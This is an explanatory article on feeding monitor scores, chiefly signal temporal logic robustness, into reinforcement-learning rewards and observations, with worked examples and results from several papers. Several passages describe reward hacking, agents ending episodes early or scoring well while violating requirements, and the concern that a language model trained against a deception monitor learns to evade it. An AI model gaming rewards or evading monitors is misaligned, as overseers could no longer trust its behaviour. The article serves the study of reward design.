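# Monitor outputs as rewards and as policy inputs in reinforcement learning

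## What a monitor measures and where its output can go

In reinforcement learning, a monitor is a program or model that evaluates whether, or how well, an agent's behaviour meets a requirement. This requirement, called the monitor's specification, may be a logical formula, a software test or a written instruction to a judge. People first used monitors to check finished systems, but in the past decade researchers have also started to use their outputs during training. A developer can add the monitor's score to the reward, give it to the agent as an additional input, give it only to a helper network that isn't needed after training, or use it only to check the trained agent. An agent rewarded for a high score may find ways to raise the score without meeting the requirement, and an agent that takes the score as an input may fail when the monitor is absent or wrong.

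### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives information about its environment, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from this information. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to increase the total reward. Training runs in episodes. In a driving simulation, for example, an episode starts from some arrangement of cars and ends at a crash or after a fixed number of steps.

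The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, a weighted sum of rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, explains that a value below 1 keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends and gives more weight to rewards that come soon. With γ at 0.99, a final reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. If a monitor's verdict is used as a reward and arrives 100 steps after the first action, a γ of 0.99 reduces its value, measured from that first action, to about 0.37 of the original.

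The state is the full condition of the environment, and the observation is the part of it that reaches the policy, often with noise. An agent in a maze may see only what is in front of it, and many different places can give it the same view of a door. In control tasks, the observation is usually a list of numbers called the observation vector. In one setting of highway-env, a simple driving simulator that several of the works below use, the vector holds the position and speed of the agent's own car and of the four nearest cars ahead, twenty numbers in all.

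Many algorithms train a policy, called the actor, alongside a second network, called the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state or action. According to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), the critic gives the actor an error signal, which is the difference between the return the critic predicted and its updated estimate one step later. An action that turns out better than predicted becomes more probable. The policy can pick actions without the critic once training ends, so a developer can give the critic information that won't be available in deployment.

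Most of the theory assumes the Markov property, which means that the distribution of next states and rewards depends only on the current state. Suppose an environment charges a penalty on the third speeding offence. If the state includes only the car's position and speed, the property fails, because two cars in the same state can face different penalties. Adding a count of past offences to the state restores the property. Any process can be made Markov by including enough of its history in the state, but the enlarged state may be too big to learn from. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that when the property holds, a policy needs no memory and off-the-shelf algorithms can find a good one.

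### What a monitor does

Classical verification tries to determine whether any possible run of a system violates a specification. Monitoring is easier because it checks only the run being observed. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) describes a basic monitor that returns "satisfied", "violated" or "don't know yet" after each new event. The paper then extends the theory to monitors that return numbers, and one of its examples shows what such a monitor must keep in memory.

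A monitor that reports the longest response time so far, for a server that acknowledges requests, needs two counters. One counts how long the current request has been waiting, and the other stores the longest wait so far. The monitor always outputs the second counter, so the output alone doesn't show whether the current request has just arrived or is about to set a new record. This distinction between the score a monitor reports and the memory it keeps (its monitor state) matters when choosing what to give a policy as input.

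Henzinger and Saraç prove that a monitor needs four counters to track the exact maximum response time for each of two kinds of request. With only three, it will underestimate the maximum for one kind. Monitoring the average response time takes three counters and a division. Unlike a maximum, the average can fall during a run.

### Signal temporal logic and its scores

Most of the formal monitors in this literature check specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements on real-valued signals over time. The smallest STL formula is a predicate, an inequality such as "the gap exceeds 10 metres". Larger formulas combine predicates with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators that range over a stretch of time: "always", "eventually" and "until". Each of these can carry time bounds, as in "eventually, within 30 seconds". The core grammar is small. A formula φ is one of

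f(x) > c, not φ, φ₁ and φ₂, φ₁ until φ₂ (within a time interval I)

and the other operators follow from these. "Eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means that "not φ" never happens.

An STL formula is either true or false of a finished signal. It also has a robustness, a number that is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails, and whose size reflects the margin. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a paper on a monitoring library of that name, gives the example of a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. One run peaks just under the limit and scores +0.048, while another scores −0.198 because its output exceeds the limit by as much as 0.198. A yes-or-no monitor would not show how close each run came to the limit.

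The score of a complex formula comes from the scores of its parts.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) > c | f(x) − c, using the reading at t |
| not φ | the score of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the minimum of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the maximum of the two scores |
| always φ, over an interval | the minimum score of φ over the interval |
| eventually φ, over an interval | the maximum score of φ over the interval |
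| φ until ψ, over an interval | for each moment in the interval, the lesser of ψ's score then and φ's lowest score before it; then the maximum over all moments |

A car must keep a gap of more than 10 metres to the car ahead, and its measured gaps are 14, 12, 9 and 13 metres. Subtracting 10 from each gives margins of 4, 2, −1 and 3. The score for "the gap always exceeds 10 metres" is the minimum margin, −1, so the run violates this requirement by one metre at the worst point. The score for "the gap eventually exceeds 10 metres" is the maximum margin, 4.

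A run of 9, 9, 9 and 9 metres also scores −1 on "always", so the score does not measure how long a violation lasted. If a formula joins a gap in metres with a speed in metres per second, "and" takes the smaller of two numbers in different units, so the result depends on how the designer scales them.

A run can score well on a conditional requirement simply because the condition never occurred. "If A then B" is shorthand for "not A, or B", so its score is the larger of the scores for "not A" and "B". Yamaguchi and colleagues give an example in which, whenever a request signal reaches 3, a grant signal must reach 3 within five time units. In one of their runs the request never reaches 3, and the formula holds with a score of +1 although the system has granted nothing. In another, the request does reach 3 and the grant falls short by 2, yet the standard score is only −1, because lowering the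 request by 1 is the smallest change that would make the formula true. They describe an extension of STL that separates inputs from outputs and gives this second run a score of −2. A learning algorithm that maximises the score will not allow for such cases, as an engineer reading a test report can, which is one reason to check how a formula scores before using it as a reward.

### Scores in the middle of an episode

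The rules above assume a finished signal, but an agent in training acts at every step, before the signal is complete. At that point, most formulas do not yet have a definite score. *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues, 2015) therefore replaces the single score with an interval, from the worst to the best score that any continuation of the signal could produce. To compute it, the monitor fills in the lowest and highest possible values for each missing reading and applies the usual rules to both ends.

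In the car example, the gap cannot fall below zero, so no future margin can be worse than −10. The gap has no firm upper limit. The table shows the results of both formulas for the four readings.

| Readings so far | "Always above 10 m" | "Eventually above 10 m" |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | between −10 and 4 | 4 or more |
| 14, 12 | between −10 and 2 | 4 or more |
| 14, 12, 9 | between −10 and −1 | 4 or more |
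| 14, 12, 9, 13 | −1 | 4 |

After two readings, the "always" formula could still end anywhere from a crash to a comfortable pass. After the third, its interval lies below zero, so a violation is certain, though its final size is not. The "eventually" formula is certain to hold from the first reading on. In general, a formula is certain to hold if its interval lies above zero, certain to be violated if the interval lies below zero, and undecided if zero is strictly inside the interval. The interval can only shrink as readings come in.

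Deshmukh and colleagues wanted this mainly to save computing time, since a simulation can stop as soon as the outcome is certain. In most of their experiments, on simulations that typically ran for several hours, it saved 10 to 20% of the time and added less than 1% overhead. The interval can't be used directly as a training reward, because a reward has to be a single number at each step. Its lower end is pessimistic until late in the episode, and for "always" it stays at −10 in the example until the last reading arrives. Using the upper end instead would be optimistic, because it doesn't reflect dangers that have not yet produced a bad reading.

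A monitor can avoid this problem by waiting. Every formula with bounded time operators has a horizon, the furthest point in the future that can affect its score. Horizons add up when operators are nested, so "at some point within 85 steps, the car drives fast for 15 steps in a row" has a horizon of 100. Once the horizon has passed, the score is exact. Yamaguchi and colleagues use a procedure called pastification, which rewrites a formula about the future as one about the past and delays the verdict by the horizon. The rule on requests and grants then becomes "if the request was at least 3 exactly five steps ago, the grant must have reached 3 at some point since."

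Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, apply the same idea in training, as a sliding window. At step t they evaluate a formula with horizon h as of step t − h, or as of step 0 if the episode is younger than that, so the window covers the most recent h steps. Suppose the car's formula requires the gap to exceed 10 metres now and at the next step, which gives it a horizon of one. The window score is the smaller of the last two margins, which is 2 after the second reading and −1 after the third and fourth. If a fifth reading of 15 metres follows, the score rises to 3 because the third reading has left the window.

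A short window gives the agent a definite number almost at once but covers only the recent past. A long window suits requirements on a whole episode but gives little information while the episode is running. For their driving task, Gómez Ruiz and colleagues train the agent using formulas with horizons of up to 10 steps, such as one that flags a car for staying too close to another for 10 steps in a row. They use formulas with horizons of 100 steps only to evaluate the agent after training.

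Even with a sliding window, robustness depends on history. Compare the car above with another whose gaps were 14, 12, 11 and 13 metres. Both now have a gap of 13 metres, and their present states could be otherwise identical, yet "always" scores −1 for one and +1 for the other. If the reward includes that score, the current state no longer determines the reward and the Markov property fails. Bozkurt and colleagues warn that this can destabilise learning, especially in algorithms that estimate values, including those with a critic. A crude remedy is to append past states to the current one. With the driving simulator's twenty-number observation and a horizon of 100 steps, the input would grow to about 2,000 numbers, so many researchers use only simple formulas or look for a more compact memory.

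### RLRom, the technique in its plain form

RLRom is an open-source tool that puts these pieces together with very little extra machinery, and for that reason it makes a good reference point. Gómez-Ruiz, Donzé and Dang (2025), in *RLRom*, built it on Gymnasium, a Python library that gives reinforcement-learning environments a common interface. Gymnasium supports wrappers: pieces of code that take an environment and return a modified one with the same interface. RLRom's wrapper sits between the environment and the learning algorithm. At every step it passes the new observation to STLRom, a monitoring library that, according to Verimag, the Grenoble laboratory behind it, computes the interval scores that Deshmukh and colleagues defined. The wrapper then updates the score of each formula and makes one or both of two changes:

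new observation = (old observation, ρ₁, ρ₂, …)

new reward = old reward + w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + …

Each ρ is the robustness of a formula the developer has written, and each w is a weight the developer sets. The observation and the reward can use different formulas. The learning algorithm does not need to change, since it still receives a list of numbers and a reward.

In the car example, with the two-step window and a weight of 0.1, the third step would append −1 to the observation vector and subtract 0.1 from the reward. At this weight, ten metres of extra margin add as much to the reward as one unit of the original reward. An earlier tool, stl-gym, replaces the original reward with the robustness of a formula, so it doesn't need a weight to balance the two, and nothing else contributes to the reward.

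The agent uses the monitor's reward only during training. The extra observation entries, however, become part of the policy's input, so the monitor has to keep running for as long as anyone uses the policy.

Gómez-Ruiz and colleagues see monitoring as useful even before its output is used in training. The *RLRom* page on PyPI, the public Python package index, gives the motivation as testing agents with interpretable monitors first and then training with those monitors. The paper describes the same order, in which a developer runs an existing agent, writes down in STL what it ought to do, and checks whether it does. For cart-pole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, the goal might be that at some point within the first 400 steps, the pole begins a stretch of 100 steps upright. In a driving episode, the paper monitors a safe-distance formula over a window of the last 15 steps.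 The formula's score turns negative after step 20 because the car had been too close on several steps between 10 and 20. The simulator's original reward was also low whenever the formula was false. This is only one episode, but a developer would want to know about such overlap before adding a term to the reward, since the new term may largely repeat what the old reward already punishes.

RLRom acknowledges that both changes can easily break the Markov assumption, so it starts with formulas that have a short horizon or none. To satisfy a requirement on a whole episode, it uses simpler local formulas that push the requirement's score in one direction. It also warns of reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the written requirement through a strategy that nobody wanted, and it treats specifications as part of the design, open to revision like the rest of it. The paper shows that the technique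 is easy to apply and reports promising results in general terms. It does not compare agents with and without the additions, or separate the effect of the extra observations from the effect of the extra reward.

### Learned monitors

Many requirements, such as "the assistant did not mislead the user", cannot be written as a formula like an inequality over sensor readings, so developers use learned monitors for them. One kind is a language-model judge, a language model that receives an instruction and a record of the agent's behaviour and returns a verdict or a grade. The record may include the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Another kind is a probe, a much smaller classifier that reads the internal activations of the agent's own network and estimates whether, for example, deception is present.

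These monitors differ from STL monitors in ways that affect every use of their output. An STL score is an exact calculation, so if it misleads, the fault lies in the formula or the sensors. A learned monitor can misjudge a case even when its instruction is clear, and the only way to find out how often is to test it on examples with known answers. A judge's grade of 0.8 also has no natural unit, unlike an STL score of 2 metres of spare gap. The agent has more influence over the evidence too, because a judge may be reading text that the agent wrote. Software tests fall between the two kinds of monitor, since they run exactly but cover only the cases that their writer thought of.

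### Four destinations

Any monitor's output can go to the reward, to the policy's inputs, to the critic alone, or nowhere in training. Putting it in the reward is the established approach in work on STL, and it lets the requirement shape behaviour directly. Gómez-Ruiz and colleagues favour also adding it to the policy's inputs, at least for short formulas. Bozkurt and colleagues instead give the policy the monitor's memory, which they keep in a reward machine (a finite-state machine that tracks progress on a task and issues the rewards), and they use robustness scores only for evaluation. Giving the output to the critic alone suits developers who have a monitor in the simulator but expect to deploy without one. Gómez-Ruiz and colleagues keep monitors for their 100-step formulas out of training because the scores are uninformative until an episode ends. Some researchers who monitor language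 models would keep a monitor out of training even if its scores were informative at every step, because they expect a model trained against a monitor to learn to evade it.

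## The case for adding monitor scores to the reward

Supporters of monitor-based rewards argue that a requirement is easier to write than a reward. Singh and Saha (2022), in *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designing a reward by hand requires thorough knowledge of the system's dynamics and becomes prohibitively hard for complex systems. They propose that the engineer specify how the finished system should behave and let a monitor turn the specification into rewards. Their simulated humanoid has an observation vector of 376 numbers, but its specification constrains only two quantities. Forward speed must exceed 0.5 metres per second at some point within five steps, and height must stay between 1 and 2 metres.

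A formula is also easier to audit. In cart-pole, the usual reward is 1 for every step on which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright and the cart is within 2 units of the centre, and −10 otherwise. *Structured Reward Shaping using Signal Temporal Logic specifications* (Balakrishnan and Deshmukh, 2019) notes that an agent can keep getting the reward of 1 until the episode ends while the cart slowly drifts. The paper's own formula requires the pole to stay within 2 degrees and the cart within 0.5 units. It also requires that, at every moment, the cart's speed is below 0.01 or later falls below it. A reader can see that steady drift violates this formula. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh argue that tightening the limits in the usual reward instead would leave too few states with a positive reward and make training slower.

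The other main argument is that an agent learns faster from a graded score than from a pass-or-fail result. Suppose a monitor gives a reward of 1 if a car reaches a flag on a hill and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent that gets halfway up receives the same reward as one that never moves, so it has nothing to learn from until it reaches the flag by chance. If the reward is proportional to the highest point reached, even the first small climb is rewarded. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, based their method on this argument.

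Neither advantage removes the need for careful design. For a simulated lunar lander, Adalat and Belardinelli defined a graded version of "soft landing" as an equally weighted sum of closeness to the pad, uprightness and slow rotation. The sum counts only once closeness reaches 0.8. The formula that uses this definition is short and readable, but they still had to choose the weights and the threshold.

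### From whole episodes to partial signals

Aksaray and colleagues brought STL robustness into reinforcement learning in 2016. They used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of future reward for every state-action pair, and treated a short history of states as one state so that the reward depended only on the current state. Balakrishnan and Deshmukh point out that the number of such states grows exponentially with the formula's horizon. Also in 2016, Li, Vasile and Belta used a closely related logic and computed a single score for the trajectory after the episode ended.

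A single reward at the end of an episode can equal the exact score the designer cares about, but it doesn't show which actions produced that score. The car with gaps of 14, 12, 9 and 13 metres scored −1 on "always above 10 metres". An algorithm that receives only this number will discourage every action in the episode, including the one that widened the gap from 9 to 13 metres.

Balakrishnan and Deshmukh therefore score partial signals. They cut the trajectory into slices of fixed length, remove the outermost "always" or "eventually" from the formula, and score what remains at each step, using the readings from that step to the end of the slice. For "the gap always exceeds 10 metres", only the inequality remains, so the four steps receive 4, 2, −1 and 3. For "the gap always eventually exceeds 10 metres", each step receives the highest margin from that step to the end of the slice, which gives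 4, 3, 3 and 3. The algorithm can learn from a slice only after the slice ends, which took 15 steps in their cart-pole test.

In that test, from early in training, the agent with the STL reward kept the pole up longer than the agent with the usual reward. But the STL formula allowed the pole to lean only 2 degrees, while the usual reward allowed 12. The result therefore supports the STL reward as a whole and doesn't show how much of the gain came from grading the score.

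Singh and Saha also give a reward at every step, but their monitor evaluates a backward-looking window as long as the formula's horizon, much like the sliding window in later work by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues. The reward for an action may then arrive several steps later, and the critic has to learn the connection between the two.

### Replacing the reward or adding to it

Both of these methods replace the environment's reward with the score. The formula must then cover everything that matters, including progress. If it said only "never fall", a walking robot could satisfy it by standing still, so Singh and Saha pair each safety requirement with a minimum speed to reach within a few steps. (One of their six robots has only the speed requirement.)

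Adding the monitor score to an existing reward keeps what the agent already learned from the old reward, but the developer must choose a weight for the score. Suppose driving too close to the car ahead earns 2 extra units of task reward and violates the gap requirement by one metre, giving a score of −1. With a weight of 1, the agent still gains 1 unit overall, so it learns to drive too close. The weight must exceed 2 for the violation to lower the total reward.

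The right weight also depends on when the monitor's score is added to the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, a score of 1 added on each of 100 steps is worth about 63 at the start of the episode, while a score of 1 added only on the last step is worth about 0.37. A developer who switches from final to step-by-step scoring without changing the weight makes the monitor's term about 170 times as strong. The sign of the scores also matters if the agent can end an episode early, because an agent that would otherwise receive only negative scores can raise its total by crashing.

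### Why a high total can hide a violation

An agent in training maximises a sum of rewards, but the score for "always" is a minimum, so the two can rank runs differently. The table compares two three-step runs under the requirement that the margin always stay positive.

| Margins | Minimum | Sum | Sum, each margin clipped at 1 | Sum, each margin clipped at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, −1 | −1 | 9 | 1 | −1 |
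| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The first run violates the requirement but earns three times as much reward as the second, which satisfies it. Clipping replaces any margin above a ceiling with the ceiling itself, which limits how much a step with a large margin can contribute. With a ceiling of 1, the second run earns more than the first.

This works for these two runs but not in general. In a ten-step episode, a run with nine steps at the ceiling of 1 and one violation at −1 scores 8, while a run that satisfies the requirement with a margin of 0.5 at every step scores only 5. A ceiling of 0 is safer because every satisfying run then scores 0 and every violating run scores less, whatever the length. However, the agent then has no incentive to keep a spare margin, and if the score is only one term in the reward, a large enough task reward can still outweigh a violation.

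Another option is to reward each step with the change in the lowest margin so far. The first run would receive 5, 0 and −6, and the second 1, 0 and 0. Without discounting, these rewards add up to −1 and 1, the exact "always" scores. However, each reward depends on an earlier minimum that the current state may not contain.

The problem also appears in trained agents. Singh and Saha trained a one-legged hopping robot using several versions of the STL score, one of which uses arithmetic and geometric means to combine the parts of a formula. The robot trained on that version had an average margin of +0.58 on the standard score over an episode, yet it broke the safety requirement in all 100 test runs.

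### Progress that the minimum hides

Taking the minimum also has a drawback, called the shadowing problem. The hopping robot must reach a certain speed, stay above a certain height and keep its body within a certain angle. Suppose its margins are 0.3 for height, 0.8 for angle and 0.4 for speed, so the formula's score is 0.3. If the speed margin rises to 2, the score stays at 0.3 and the agent gets no extra reward for the improvement. Singh and Saha observe that this mostly hides gains in speed, because speed can keep rising while height and angle have to stay within a fixed range.

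One alternative replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation, the log-sum-exp function:

−(1/β) · log(e^(−βρ₁) + e^(−βρ₂) + …)

Here the ρs are the scores of the parts, and a larger β brings the result closer to the true minimum. The function is smooth, which helps gradient-based algorithms, but the larger scores still have very little influence. It can also get the sign wrong. With β at 10, two parts that each hold by 0.05 combine to about −0.02, which would normally mean a violation.

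Singh and Saha designed a different metric, which they call SSS, for smoothened summation-subtraction. For n parts it is

(sum of the scores − d · erf(μd)) / n

where d is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, μ is a setting that they fix at 0.3, and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows from 0. Every part now contributes, and a large imbalance reduces the score. Three parts at 1, 1 and 1 score 1. Three parts at 5, 5 and −1 score about 1.02, so a formula with one failed part scores slightly higher than one with none.

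Singh and Saha accept such errors. They cite a proof by Várnai and Dimarogonas that no version of "and" can be smooth, always have the right sign, and return x when every part scores x. They give up the guarantee of the right sign, arguing that a reward only has to lead to good behaviour. An agent could learn good behaviour from negative scores even if the specification were too strict for any agent to satisfy. This is a fair defence of a score that is too low by a constant amount, but a weaker one of a score that lets one part of a formula compensate for another, because that can change which behaviour gets the highest reward.

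In their experiments, the trade worked. The table compares the standard minimum with SSS on six simulated robots, each tested 100 times after training.

| Robot | Distance, minimum | Distance, SSS | Safe runs, minimum | Safe runs, SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 307.7 | 541.9 | no safety requirement | no safety requirement |
| Hopper | 12.1 | 17.3 | 99 | 100 |
| Ant | 35.0 | 85.0 | 99 | 100 |
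| Walker | 8.6 | 18.7 | 99 | 100 |
| Swimmer | −1.6 | 7.2 | 100 | 99 |
| Humanoid | 6.7 | 26.8 | 99 | 100 |

The robots trained on the minimum were safe but slow, as expected from the shadowing problem, and the swimmer went backwards. SSS made all six travel further with almost no loss of safety. The 100 tests vary the conditions for a trained controller, not the training, so they don't show how much luck in training affected the results. Singh and Saha also tuned SSS's settings on the hopper, while the rival metrics used settings from earlier papers.

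The minimum also hides progress over time. After the car's 9-metre reading, its score on "always" cannot rise above −1, however well the agent drives. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications through Causation-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, address this with a score that measures how far the present reading is from causing a violation. For the car's formula, this distance is the current margin, so the four steps receive 4, 2, −1 and 3, and the reward recovers when the gap widens again. For "speed above 5 or accelerating", a car at speed 10 that is slowing down by 2 receives 5, the larger of its two margins. If a formula contains a deadline, a poor reading lowers the score only to the extent that no other moment before the deadline can make up for it.

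Tang and colleagues trained agents on four tasks with ten random seeds each. On cart-pole, agents trained with the causation reward met the full formula in 43% of tests, compared with 10% for agents trained with a hand-written reward. Training on this task failed with the standard score, log-sum-exp and SSS. On the walker, agents met the formula in 71% of tests with the causation reward, 36% with SSS and 21% with the hand-written reward. On the hopper, the rates were 83% with the causation reward, 67% with SSS and 35% with the hand-written reward.

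In the fourth task, which was to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, no agent met the full formula. Tang and colleagues explain that the formula allowed 40 steps to reach a goal about 200 steps away. The hand-written reward did slightly better on safety alone (45% of tests against 42%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The comparison with the other STL rewards may also reflect a difference in inputs, because the causation agents took a window of recent states, while Tang and colleagues describe the earlier methods as using single states.

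Causation rewards do not solve the summing problem, because the agent still maximises a total. For a simple "always" formula, the reward at each step is the current margin, so the run with margins of 5, 5 and −1 still earns 9, while the run with margins of 1, 1 and 1 earns 3.

### Potential-based shaping

A developer may want a monitor to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add a reward that has this property. The developer picks a function Φ, called the potential, that assigns a number to every state, such as the current safety margin. On each move from a state s to the next state s′, the agent receives its normal reward plus

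γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

which is the discounted next potential minus the current one. Over three steps, the extra rewards contribute this much to the return:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) = γ³Φ₃ − Φ₀

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potential of the final state is zero, only −Φ₀ remains, which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return from that state shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

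For example, suppose two runs start at a margin of 3. The first then goes through margins of 5, 5 and −1, the second through 1, 1 and 1, and both end in a state with potential zero. Without discounting, the extra rewards are 2, 0, −6 and 1 in the first run and −2, 0, 0 and −1 in the second, which add up to −3 in both cases.

The guarantee holds only if the shaping term uses the same discount factor as the return and the potential stays bounded when episodes can go on forever. All final states must also have a potential of zero, or at least contribute the same leftover amount. If the developer omits the last shaping reward in the example, the totals become −4 and −2, and the agent has an incentive to end the episode with a high margin.

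The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. Since the two runs above receive the same total, shaping gives the agent no lasting reason to prefer the one that satisfies the requirement. If the original reward omits a requirement, the developer has to change the goal to make the agent respect it, for instance by adding a reward at the end of the episode based on the monitor's verdict. The developer can then use the graded score as a potential to guide the agent towards that verdict. This combination also avoids the summing problem, because the graded scores cancel and the verdict determines which run receives more reward.

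Some potentials depend on both the environment's state and the monitor's memory, such as the lowest margin so far or the current stage of a task. The extra rewards still cancel over a whole episode. But the same environment state can have different potentials, and the value network can't distinguish them unless it takes the memory as an input. In Q-learning, the policy chooses actions directly from the value estimates, so it must observe the memory too. Any policy also needs the memory if the original reward depends on it, because the best action may then differ between two histories that end in the same environment state.

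Reward machines can produce such potentials automatically. Adalat and Belardinelli note that these potentials change only when the machine moves between stages. An agent partway through a long stage gets no sign that it is approaching the next one.

### Quantitative reward monitors

Adalat and Belardinelli provide the most direct test of graded scores, comparing a graded monitor with a pass-or-fail monitor and a hand-written reward on twelve tasks. Their formulas use linear temporal logic on finite traces, a relative of STL that has "always", "eventually" and "until" but no time bounds. The designer writes functions that turn each state into basic scores between 0 and 1. "Not" subtracts a score from 1, and the other operators take minimums and maximums, as in STL. The common scale avoids mixing metres with degrees, though the designer still decides which readings count as 0 and 1.

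An algorithm builds the monitor from the innermost parts of the formula outwards. Each basic statement gets a register, a memory cell for its score. "And" adds a register for the minimum of two others, "always" adds one for the lowest score so far, and "eventually" adds one for the highest. "Until" adds registers for the lowest score of its first part, the highest score of its second, and the combined result. The algorithm stores what it builds for each subformula and reuses it if the subformula appears again. The number of states and transitions grows only in proportion to the length of the formula.

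At every step, the monitor updates its registers and gives a reward equal to the final register's value multiplied by a weight. If a task has several formulas, their rewards are added together. Cart-pole has two formulas, "always balanced" with a weight of 4 and "eventually always at the goal" with a weight of 2. The balance score falls from 1 when the pole is upright to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians. The goal score is the cart's position divided by the goal position of 2.

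Suppose the angle is 0.02, then 0.10, then 0.05 radians, and the cart is now at position 1. The balance scores are 0.90, 0.52 and 0.76, so the "always" register holds the lowest of these, 0.52. On the run so far, "eventually always" reduces to the latest score, so the goal part is 0.5. The monitor gives a reward of 4 × 0.52 + 2 × 0.5, or about 3.1. A pass-or-fail monitor would give 4 for balance and nothing for the goal until the cart came within 0.1 of it, so the agent would get no signal about which way to move.

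Adalat and Belardinelli treat safety formulas differently from other formulas and identify them by the absence of "until" and "eventually". After a violation, the monitor gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the episode and blocks the rewards from all other formulas, so the agent can't make up for the violation with good scores later. The agent keeps the reward it earned earlier, so a violation near the end of an episode lowers its total reward only slightly unless the fixed reward is strongly negative.

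The design has two weaknesses. First, the value of an "eventually" register never falls and is added to the reward at every step, so if reaching a goal ends the episode, an agent may collect more reward by waiting just short of it. Second, the learner in the formal model sees the environment's state and the monitor's location but not the registers. Two runs can match in state and location but differ in their lowest balance scores, and so in their rewards. The accompanying proof that a policy needs no further memory seems to hold only if the learner also sees the registers.

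Adalat and Belardinelli used tabular Q-learning on the six grid-world tasks, with 500 training runs each. On the six continuous tasks they used proximal policy optimisation, a common actor-critic method, with ten runs each. They measured task completion, which the agents never received, at the end of every training episode and averaged it, so the figures reflect both how fast an agent learned and how good it became.

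| Task | Hand-written reward | Pass-or-fail monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| Cart-pole | 44.7% | 30.9% | 33.3% |
| Mountain car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Bipedal walker | 16.8% | 7.4% | 14.4% |
| Lunar lander | 57.5% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Frozen lake | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |
| Cliff walking | 85.3% | 84.4% | 85.0% |
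| Taxi | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Island navigation | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Conveyor belt | 61.0% | 27.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban | 50.2% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

The graded monitor beat the pass-or-fail monitor on every task except frozen lake. The hand-written reward was the best of the three on nine tasks, and the graded monitor clearly beat it only on mountain car and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The comparison somewhat favors the hand-written rewards, because some of them use information unavailable to the agent, while Adalat and Belardinelli restricted the monitors' formulas to information the agent has.

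The largest gain, 90 percentage points on acrobot, did not come from grading alone. The graded monitor also had an extra formula that rewarded upward speed, and it gave reaching the goal a weight of 50, compared with 10 in the pass-or-fail monitor. The graded monitor for mountain car also had an extra formula for speed. On cart-pole, pendulum and the bipedal walker, the two monitors used the same formulas and weights, and the gains were 2, 27 and 7 points. Even the pendulum result may exaggerate the benefit of grading, because the pass-or-fail monitor counts the pendulum as upright only if the cosine of its angle is exactly 1, which will almost never be true of a moving pendulum when it is measured.

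Grading had little chance to help on the grid worlds, because the "graded" monitors for frozen lake, cliff walking, taxi and island navigation also used pass-or-fail statements. Adalat and Belardinelli considered scoring the distance to the goal in cliff walking, but found that this did not beat the pass-or-fail monitor, probably because high scores around the hazards attract the agent to them. The results on speed are also mixed. On all three tasks from a set of safety grid worlds, rewards settled after fewer episodes with the pass-or-fail monitor (71 against 144 on island navigation, 468 against 518 on conveyor belt, and 71 against 103 on Sokoban), though completion was slightly lower.

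Overall, these experiments support using graded scores for continuous tasks where the designer can define a good measure of progress. They are much weaker evidence that a formula can replace a well-made reward.

### Rewards from a precomputed tube

A more recent method avoids scoring the formula during training. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, first compute a spatiotemporal tube, a region that moves and changes size over time. Any trajectory that stays inside the tube from start to finish satisfies the STL formula. For a tube with a circular or spherical cross-section, the reward at time t is

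k · (radius at t − distance from the centre at t)

where k is a positive weight. The reward is positive inside the tube, negative outside and highest at the centre. Since the tube already encodes the deadlines and the order of goals, the agent only needs to know the time and its own state, and Jagabathula and colleagues add the time to the observation vector.

In the first case study, a wheeled robot has to stay in one region from second 15 to second 20, reach another between seconds 33 and 35, and avoid two obstacles. Computing the tube took about a minute, and training took about an hour. A cart-pole task and a spacecraft task each took about 15 minutes to train. An existing controller that calculates its actions directly from the tube exceeded the spacecraft's actuator limits, while the trained policy stayed within them.

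The tube's radius limits the reward on any one step, as clipping does, but the summing problem remains because a long stretch near the centre can still outweigh a brief exit. For tubes with a box-shaped cross-section, the reward also adds up the margins in each dimension. In cart-pole, with equal weights and an angle band of 15 degrees (0.26 radians) on either side, a perfectly upright pole would more than compensate for a cart 0.1 units outside its band.

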